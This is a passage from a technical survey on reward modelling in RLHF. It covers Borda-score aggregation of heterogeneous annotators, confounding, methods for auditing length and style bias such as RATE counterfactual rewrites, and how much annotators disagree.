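where $z$ is drawn from the responses that people compared. The right-hand side is the average rate at which $y$ beats other responses, known as its Borda score after an eighteenth-century voting rule. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the reward ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores.

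Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of an assistant for college applicants. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, matters a great deal to those students and is a minor nuisance to everyone else. If most annotators come from high-income families, the reward will be higher for responses that omit it.

Suppose annotators compare three answers about paying for college, one on the grant, one on scholarships and one on budgeting. Low-income annotators rank them grant, scholarships, budgeting, and high-income annotators rank them scholarships, budgeting, grant. Annotators always choose the answer they rank higher, and each pair of answers comes up equally often. The next table gives the Borda scores and the rewards that fit them, with the reward for the budgeting answer set to zero.

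| Share of low-income annotators | Grant | Scholarships | Budgeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%: Borda score | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 20%: reward | −0.70 | 1.89 | 0 |
| 60%: Borda score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 60%: reward | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| 80%: Borda score | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 80%: reward | 2.60 | 1.89 | 0 |

The grant answer moves from last place to first even though nobody's preferences change. A developer who recruits more annotators from one group can change the reward this way without noticing.

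With 60% low-income annotators, the grant answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40 but gets only the second-highest reward. The scholarships answer ranks first because everyone prefers it to the budgeting answer, which raises its average win rate. The reward model then predicts that only 42% of people prefer the grant answer to the scholarships answer, when 60% do. Some developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* identifies the result as the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in pairwise comparisons. Here it would put the grant answer first.

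Neither rule accounts for how much the answer matters to each person. If the grant information made the answer better by 10 points for a low-income student and worse by 1 point for a high-income student, including it would add 1.2 points on average even if only 20% of students were low-income. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ordering by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. The learned reward does follow average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. This may hold for tired annotators, but not in the grant example, where the disagreement is concentrated on one answer.

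### Which responses people compared

The Borda score is an average over the responses that people compared, so it can change when the mix of responses changes. In the example with 60% low-income annotators, suppose the budgeting answer makes up one in ten sampled responses instead of one in three, with the other two equally common. The scholarships answer then gains less from beating the budgeting answer, and the grant answer moves into first place. The order switches when the budgeting answer's share falls below one in five.

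*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. If no Bradley–Terry reward fits the population's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution of sampled responses, even with unlimited data. Pooling groups usually rules out an exact fit, even if each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, because averaging sigmoid curves does not give another sigmoid.

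Munos and colleagues point out that a model largely avoids this dependence if it takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. However, such a model does not give each response its own score. For an ordinary reward model, the theorem means that changing the source models, the sampling settings or the rules for removing duplicates can change the reward, even if the same people label the data. Near-duplicates are a particular risk because language models often phrase one answer in many ways. Adding paraphrases of the budgeting answer would help the scholarships answer, although they contain no new information about what people want.

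The problem is worse when a whole type of response is missing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the language model generates only secular replies, this difference cannot appear in the annotators' choices.

To see how often this happens, they sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models and checked them against two dimensions from the World Values Survey. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned towards traditional values over secular ones, and 30% included one that emphasised security over self-expression. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

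They then fine-tuned models to favour each kind of value, using PRISM prompts. Models trained on the original responses, which came from 21 source models, beat their starting models only about half the time. Models trained on deliberately varied responses from a single model won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A GPT-4o judge both labelled the training pairs and evaluated the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the responses but does not measure how well the method captures real people's preferences. The results also suggest that using many source models does not guarantee a wide range of views.

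### When people's aims affect both prompts and labels

In many datasets, people write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this as confounding, because a person's hidden aim or expertise affects both the text and the label. For example, medical experts may ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers. If developers instead assigned prompts to annotators at random, pooling the labels would average over everyone.

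Suppose experts write 90% of the drug-dose questions in the training data and prefer the technical answer 80% of the time, while other people prefer it 30% of the time. The technical answer then wins 75% of the recorded comparisons. If experts write 10% of these questions after deployment, it should win 35%. A reward model that has learned to favour technical answers will then be wrong for most users, although it described the training data accurately.

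Giving the reward model information about the annotator does not always solve this. To predict what a non-expert would want from a specialised answer, the model needs training examples in which non-experts judge such answers, or at least answers with similar features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this requirement overlap. They tested how much it matters on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts differ, because people looking for harmful behaviour write different requests from people looking for help. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels to each part based on the other part's aim, which made it possible to vary how often the prompt type and the aim matched.

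Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 examples at each level of matching. All three received the annotator's aim. The simplest added it to the input. The second built one shared representation of the text and had a separate output for each aim. The third added adversarial training to the second design, which meant training an extra network to predict the aim from the shared representation and training the reward model to make that prediction difficult. The table shows accuracy on mismatched test pairs, such as replies to ordinary requests for help that an annotator judged for harmlessness.

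| Training prompts that match the aim | Aim added to input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When every training prompt matched the aim, none of the models did much better than guessing on mismatched pairs, and adversarial training didn't help. The adversarial model still got 68.4% of matched pairs right, so an ordinary test set would have hidden the failure. Making 10% of the prompts mismatched raised its accuracy on mismatched pairs by 5.4 percentage points, more than any design change did at any level of matching. Its accuracy on matched pairs fell only slightly, to 66.3%, when half the prompts were mismatched.

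The mismatched labels were synthetic, and the team trained small networks on fixed outputs from a language model instead of adapting the language model itself. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to a full reward model, but some overlap should still be necessary.

### Using annotator information

Annotator information helps a reward model when it predicts a real difference in what people want, the training data has enough overlap, and the same information is available at deployment. A service for doctors could reasonably use a reward output trained on doctors' choices. Recruitment wave is a poor input because future users do not belong to one. Developers need to test separately whether a reward learned from one annotator pool works for another, and some training methods treat the pools as different environments.

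Developers can create overlap by giving the same prompts to people with different aims or backgrounds. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people answered. Asking annotators to explain their choices, as Community Alignment did for 44% of comparisons, can also reveal aims that nobody thought to record.

If developers know the group during training but not during deployment, they can predict each group's choice and average the predictions, weighting each group by its expected share of users. They then choose the weights deliberately instead of inheriting them from the mix of annotators they happened to recruit. But the average may still rank the grant answer low for the students who need it.

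Another option is to learn about the user from a few of their choices. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward models, which combine a small set of shared reward functions using different weights for each person. With five shared functions, fitting the model to a new user requires estimating only five weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether a model can infer a person's reward function from a few example choices without fitting anything for that person. Both approaches require a user who is willing to compare some responses first.

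*MiCRo* (2025) works without recorded groups by modeling the data as a mixture of several hidden subgroups, each with its own reward. It uses the prompt to estimate how much weight each subgroup should get. Under confounding, these weights may reflect the kind of person who wrote such prompts in the training data, even if a different kind of person writes them at deployment.

Hidden groups of annotators are also difficult to discover when the data contains only anonymous pairs. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is the natural compromise. If the rankings were instead B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair would still split evenly, but the compromise would be A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator in general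 and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Developers who collect rankings should therefore keep them, along with anonymous annotator identifiers, even if they split the rankings into pairs for training.

When the context was not recorded, a reward model can at least estimate how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They use these ranges to calculate $r^2$, the share of variation in scores that the text explains. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and 0.77 on the harmlessness part, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The drop showed that the combined data mixed different aims, even though the aims were not labeled.

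They also used the low end of each range as a cautious reward. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The cautious reward from another version of the method did so 13.4% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. This caution suits cases where disagreement is a sign of danger, but it would also count against the Pell Grant answer, because the low end of that answer's range reflects the students who have no use for it.

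## Measuring how much a reward model relies on a feature

It is hard to tell from ordinary responses how much a reward model relies on a feature such as length, because longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too. Developers can choose between several measurement procedures, and the more informative ones take more work. Each procedure requires scoring a fixed collection of responses, called an audit set, and the results depend on which responses the set contains.

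### Correlation over all responses

The cheapest check is to score every response in the audit set and correlate the rewards with the feature. This can go badly wrong when the responses answer different prompts. Suppose the audit set contains two answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.8 |

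Within each prompt, the longer answer scores 0.2 lower. The correlation between length and reward over all four answers is still about +0.87, which could be mistaken for a strong preference for length, but it is positive only because prompt 2 has both longer answers and higher rewards.

Those higher rewards may be arbitrary, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. Subtracting 2 from both rewards for prompt 2 would not change the loss or the ranking of responses within any prompt, but it would change the pooled correlation from +0.87 to −0.99.

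Researchers still use pooled correlations as evidence about length. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training dataset, examined five responses to each of 5,000 prompts, found a pooled correlation of 0.31 between length and reward, and concluded that length was not the dominant factor. A more useful figure from the same analysis is that the reward model preferred the longest of the five responses for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the roughly 20% expected if length had nothing to do with reward. So the model somewhat favored the longest answer within prompts, although that answer may also have been the best.

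### Correlation within each prompt

The obvious fix is to calculate the correlation separately for each prompt and average the results. This removes the effect of differences between prompts and matches how best-of-N works, since it always selects among responses to the same prompt. It requires more than two responses per prompt, because a correlation over two points is always +1 or −1.

Fein and colleagues calculated both kinds of correlation in their audit of five reward models. Four were recent models, most of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The within-prompt figures use 64 responses to each prompt, which was either a general instruction from AlpacaEval or a school mathematics problem from GSM8K. The last column shows how often the reward model preferred the correct answer to an incorrect one in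 the test with concise and padded mathematics answers.

| Reward model | Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K | Accuracy, concise → padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 49.5% → 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 81.2% → 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 75.2% → 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 84.9% → 71.0% |
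| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 79.3% → 67.5% |

All four recent models have clearly positive pooled correlations, but padding a correct answer made each of them less likely to choose it. Someone who looked only at the pooled correlations might add a length penalty to a reward model that already penalises length. The within-prompt correlations are much closer to zero, and far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023.

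The choice of statistic also matters when judging a correction. Fein and colleagues tested a length correction by Huang and colleagues. It reduced the average size of the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

A within-prompt correlation still cannot show that length causes the higher reward, because the longer answers to a prompt may also be better. It doesn't measure the size of the effect either. If every extra 100 tokens added exactly 0.001 to the reward, the correlation would be +1, so reporting the slope as well is useful. The correlation covers only the range of lengths in the audit set. This may be one reason why AllenAI-Llama-8B shows almost no correlation on GSM8K but loses 25 points of accuracy when answers grow to nearly three times their length.

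### Regression on several features

Longer answers tend to contain more examples, more lists and more technical terms. Regression estimates the weight of each feature while holding the other measured features fixed. With the features collected in a list $\Phi$, *Reward Bias Substitution* defines the linear reliance of a reward $r$ as

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

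where the averages run over the audit set. These are the weights of the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the reward. They inherit the problem with reward levels described above, but subtracting each prompt's average from the rewards and the features solves it.

Suppose that length and number of examples each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that the reward is 0.5 times the number of examples. A regression on length alone gives length a weight of 0.4. A regression on both correctly gives length a weight of 0 and examples a weight of 0.5, but it requires someone to have counted the examples. The estimated weights are also less precise when two features nearly always occur together. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight is about 3.2 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated.

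*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) used this kind of regression on people's ratings of AI responses, controlling for the prompt, the model that wrote the response and the response's position. Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the accompanying survey of people's priorities did not include it. The source model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations, and adding all the response features raised this to 25.6%. Without the control for source model, a regression could easily have attributed a better model's higher ratings to its writing habits.

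The weight on length was also higher for longer prompts and for controversial topics. A single weight for a reward model would hide such differences, so it makes sense to run the regression separately for each main type of prompt. No regression can adjust for unmeasured aspects of quality, which often include factual accuracy.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, only in a chosen feature. The difference between their rewards directly estimates how much the reward model relies on that feature. For some features, a few lines of code can produce exact pairs, for instance by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Changing length, tone or jargon requires a rewrite, which developers usually get by asking a language model to change that feature and nothing else.

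Language models asked to change only one feature of a text often change others too. In an example from *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a model asked to make a text more informal also added filler phrases, which lengthened the sentences and changed the text's reading difficulty. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when rewriting text to change something else. If the reward model penalizes typos, these corrections raise the rewrite's score, and a comparison with the original wrongly counts that increase as an effect of the target feature.

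Their solution is to rewrite each text twice and compare the rewards of the two rewrites, ignoring the original's. In one test, they added misspellings to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the expected effect of zero.

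For a response $y$ that lacks the feature, the RATE estimate is

$$\delta = r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ is a rewrite that adds the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,0)$ is a rewrite that removes it. For a response that already has the feature, the order is reversed. Averaging over many responses gives the reward model's reliance on the feature.

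Reber and colleagues prove that this average is correct if the unintended changes follow the same distribution whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and if their effect on the reward adds to the target feature's effect without altering it. For example, if unintended changes contribute 0.3 on average to both versions, the 0.3 cancels out in the subtraction.

The assumption about direction is doubtful for length. A language model usually has to add content to lengthen an answer, and it may add an example or a caveat that the shortening rewrite then removes. If lengthening adds an example half the time, shortening removes it, and the reward model gives an answer 0.4 more reward for including an example, then 0.2 of the estimated effect of length comes from examples. RATE therefore measures the effect of length as a particular language model adds it under a particular instruction.

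RATE did well in tests where the right answer was known. As Reber and colleagues misspelled more words in the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. They also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and made the long reviews in the audit set increasingly positive. A plain comparison of long and short reviews then showed a large effect of length, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, while RATE's again stayed near zero.

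On real reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects of length than RATE did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That may overstate the case, because a small effect on each response can still matter when best-of-N or reinforcement learning keeps selecting for it. The second rewrite may also not fully undo the first. In one of their examples, an answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134 originally, 0.174 after lengthening and 0.163 after shortening again. The estimated effect of length falls from 0.040 with one rewrite to 0.010 with two. Part of this fall is legitimate, because both rewrites tidied the text and comparing them removes that effect. But the shortened version also kept some of the explanation added in the longer one, so the two differed less than they should have.

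RATE separately estimates the effects of lengthening short answers and of shortening long ones, which can differ. The effect of lengthening is more relevant if the worry is that a policy will learn to pad its answers. Rewards from different models are also on different scales. In the audit by Fein and colleagues, chosen responses outscored rejected ones by an average of 10.7 under Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 under AllenAI-Llama-8B. Reber and colleagues therefore divide the effects by the spread of the rewards before comparing models. The rewriting is fairly inexpensive, as rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

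### Checking the rewrites

Some rewrites fail. When a response was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. When Reber and colleagues asked for a more negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, they got a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Researchers can catch problems like these by reading a sample of the rewrites.

Small changes of meaning are harder to catch, and language models may not catch them reliably. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gave four model judges passages with a small alteration in meaning, either on its own or within a broader rewrite. The judges wrongly approved the altered passage 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite. One judge rejected a change from "often" to "always" on its own, but called it minor and approved the passage when it was part of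 a broader rewrite. With a checklist, three of the judges approved at most one altered passage each, though the fourth still approved 19 of 80. Rewrites don't have to be perfect, however, since *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to find what sways model judges, derives a limit on the error caused by unintended changes that shrinks as those changes become small relative to the intended one.

A reward may also shift simply because the wording changed. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show this problem in a language model's answers to medical questions. Changing the patient's gender altered the answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing one sentence altered it 14.1% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a neutral paraphrase that changes about as many words.

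How much neutral rewording affects the measurement depends on the statistic. If it raises some rewards by 0.5 and lowers as many others by 0.5, the changes cancel in an average that keeps the signs, as RATE's does. A measure based on absolute changes would show an effect of 0.5. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises surface features in the chosen response, then records the absolute change in its reward lead over the rejected response and whether the preference flips. Without a paraphrase control, the absolute change mixes reliance on the feature with general sensitivity to wording. *DynaCF* also assigns a sensitivity of zero to any pair without a valid rewrite, so a low average could partly reflect missing rewrites.

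### Comparing the reward model with people

Counterfactual pairs show what a reward model relies on, but not whether people would agree with it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected human judgements of the pairs as well. They studied length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they used RATE to make 100 pairs of a base response $y_i$ and a version $y_i'$ that exaggerated the feature, and took the majority view of three people on each pair. They then calculated two rates:

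$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i') > r(x_i,y_i)\big], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|m_i - h_i\big|$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is 1 if most people prefer the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise. Skew is the share of pairs where $m_i = 1$, and miscalibration is the share where $m_i \neq h_i$. If most people prefer the exaggerated version in 30 pairs out of 100 and the reward model scores it higher in 30 other pairs, both have a skew of 30%, but miscalibration is 60%.

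Overall, the models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. The individual features show why skew should be compared with human preferences. The models' skew was highest for structured answers, at 89.5%, but people preferred structure about as often, and miscalibration was the lowest of the five features. The models preferred longer answers 60.1% of the time, while people preferred them only 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the models' skew was close to neutral at 47.5%, but people preferred jargon only 20.9% of the time. The models' miscalibration on jargon was above 50%, higher than the roughly 49% expected if they had chosen the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time.

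Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The training data partly explains this difference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. Responses with jargon probably had other qualities the annotators liked, and most people rejected jargon in pairs that isolated it.

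Some of these pairs are not clean tests of surface features. The instruction for making an answer vague was to leave out detail, which made the vague version worse by design, so preferring it reflects a failure to recognise quality as much as reliance on style. The paper's appendix gives the same instruction for undoing structure as for undoing flattery. This may be a misprint, but if the team used it, the structure pairs did not differ as intended. With about 100 pairs per feature, each human percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

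### Other biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested many features besides length, and several of their tests used exact pairs. Adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Every model also usually preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one, although AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged answer on one dataset. To test for sycophancy, they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the reward model otherwise got right. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

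The order of the answer options also affected accuracy. In one test, the question listed several options in a sentence, with the correct one either first or last, while the response being scored stayed the same. The DeBERTa model did better when the correct option came last, and the others generally did better when it came first. The size of the effect depended heavily on the subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the accuracy gap was 24.3 points on mathematics problems and zero on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, so an audit on only one of these would have been misleading about the other.

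To measure sensitivity to model-specific style, Fein and colleagues used ten language models and calculated how probable each one found a given response. For a language model $m$, they defined

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

where $s_m$ is the log-probability of the response divided by its length in bytes. A high value means that the response is more typical of $m$ than of the other models. Over 4,800 responses, the average size of the correlation between this value and the reward was only 0.08 to 0.12, but some individual correlations were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

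Fein and colleagues interpret this as evidence that style contaminates the reward. It is weaker evidence than their other results because it is a pooled correlation that does not control for quality. Responses that resemble a fairly recent model's writing may be better than those that resemble an older model's. Testing this properly would require rewriting the same answer in the styles of different models.

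### Features nobody thought to test

All these procedures require someone to name the feature first. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) instead has a language model repeatedly propose and refine descriptions of possible biases. Using this method, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented facts. An auditor would probably have thought to test for invented facts, but perhaps not for redundant spacing. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that trains a model to express a reward model's preferences as readable scoring criteria.

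Descriptions like these are best treated as hypotheses to test with counterfactual pairs. Even a thorough audit covers only the responses in its audit set, so it cannot guarantee that a remedy will still work once a policy is optimised against the corrected reward.

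## Checking whether the feature still predicts preference at deployment

An audit can show that a reward model relies on length, but finding out whether the people who will use the system still prefer longer answers takes new human judgements. Suppose people chose the longer response in 60% of the training pairs. If that preference persists at deployment, the longer response will still win about 60% of the time. If the preference has vanished, the figure will be about 50%, and if it has reversed, the figure will be clearly less than 50%.

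If length no longer predicts preference at deployment, it mostly adds noise to the ranking, and a developer can usually remove its influence with little downside. If the relation has reversed, relying on length will usually cause more ranking errors than ignoring it, and the larger the reversal, the more removing its influence helps. If the relation has persisted, removing length's influence will probably make the reward model less accurate, so the developer needs some other reason to do it, such as that people's quick choices may differ from what the developer wants the policy to achieve.

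### When people prefer longer answers

The best controlled evidence on experts comes from law. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising lawyers compare client emails, checklists, contract clauses and similar documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them, with prompts asking for excellent, good or intermediate quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and the lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time. To separate quality from length, the researchers kept the excellent document and regenerated the weaker one so that it was longer by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

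A simple model splits the original lead over 50% into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that does not:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives $L = 13.3$ percentage points and $Q = 7.0$, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the lead, with a confidence interval from about 43% to 94%. The regenerated documents may also have contained more useful analysis, so $L$ can't be treated as a pure preference for length. Which document was longer seems to have mattered more than how much longer it was. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the length gap was under about 340 words and 65.7% of the time when it was over 960.

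Results differ for short questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues used single-sentence questions from the public site Chatbot Arena, and their human judges preferred the lengthened version of an answer only about a third of the time. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), judges saw two correct answers to the same question, one of which backtracked partway through. They strongly preferred the shorter answer without backtracking, though they may have disliked the backtracking more than the length.

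The preference can also reverse as the difference in length grows. In *Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, annotators showed a weak tendency to favour the longer response when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. In the dataset behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A reward that rises steadily with length could rank most pairs like these correctly but still be wrong about the much longer answers that optimisation may later produce.

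People also differ in how much length affects their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* estimated this weight for each PRISM participant and found an average of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven rates longer answers lower, other things being equal. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, so a direct request is a useful sign of what someone wants. A typical participant's six conversations were too few to estimate that person's weight reliably.

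Longer answers can win comparisons without serving people better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that preference was associated with lower scores on safety-critical criteria. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) linked longer tutoring replies to lower understanding in the student's next turn, although students who were already confused may have received longer explanations. In a small experiment with 24 people, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people judged incorrect AI reasoning most accurately when the explanations were medium-length. The experiment did not measure preference.

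### What style control revealed about public rankings

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry strength to each. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the fit:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big)$$

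Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z$ lists the differences in style, and $\gamma$ gives the effect of each difference on the vote. For length, the difference is $(\ell_A - \ell_B)/(\ell_A + \ell_B)$, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Length had by far the largest effect of any style feature. After controlling for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. The site later added emoji and emotional tone to the controls, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains.

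A year later, users on another platform still preferred longer responses. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking built from comparisons that people make during their own chats. A response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other response and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Users also tended to prefer the response that took longer to load, which may mean that the ranking's statistical model omits some other feature of these responses.

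These rankings show that length still predicted choices in general chat in 2024 and 2025, but not that people wanted length for its own sake. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and their estimate of length's effect would include that improvement. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

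The chat rankings and the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues may differ because of what the extra words add. In ordinary pairs, the longer answer often contains something the other lacks, while in counterfactual pairs, a rewrite that only adds length tends to add padding. A developer therefore needs fresh labels on both kinds of pair. If labelers prefer the longer response in ordinary pairs but the shorter one in counterfactual pairs, length is a proxy for content and may be worth keeping.

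### Whether other annotators would choose differently

OpenAI's 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process. The researchers agreed with their hired labellers on the best of four summaries only 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

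In the InstructGPT test on held-out contractors, run three years later, Ouyang and colleagues report accuracies of 72.4% for familiar contractors and 69.6% for unfamiliar ones, but an appendix swaps the two figures. The swap is probably a slip, since the main text has the more plausible order. In either order, the figures do not cover a move to a different kind of annotator.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowdworkers' labels with experts' labels in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison. The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer, so the "majority" expert label often depends on how the analyst breaks ties. The main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too.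 The two groups gave different labels in 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

Yet experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order in both datasets. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, up for some and down for others, too little to change the order. Jha shows that this was partly luck, because two neighbouring models in the MultiPref ranking were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. If win rates were disturbed by the same amount, the chance of at least one model changing rank would be 28% with six models, 86% with ten and 99.97% with twenty.

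A reward model trains on individual labels, so agreement between rankings gives it little protection. But the 9.2% does not prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If there were no ties and every annotator in both groups independently picked the generally preferred response 82% of the time, the two experts would still agree on one response and the two crowdworkers on the other in about 9% of the comparisons that pass Jha's filter. A better check would use all comparisons that split the four annotators two against two. If the groups did not differ, both experts would oppose both crowdworkers in only a third of these comparisons. Jha did not train reward models on the two sets of labels, and describes the effect on reward models as a conjecture.

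Deciding which annotators to keep can matter as much as deciding whom to hire. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who gave conflicting ratings to the same or similar material. One PRISM participant rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

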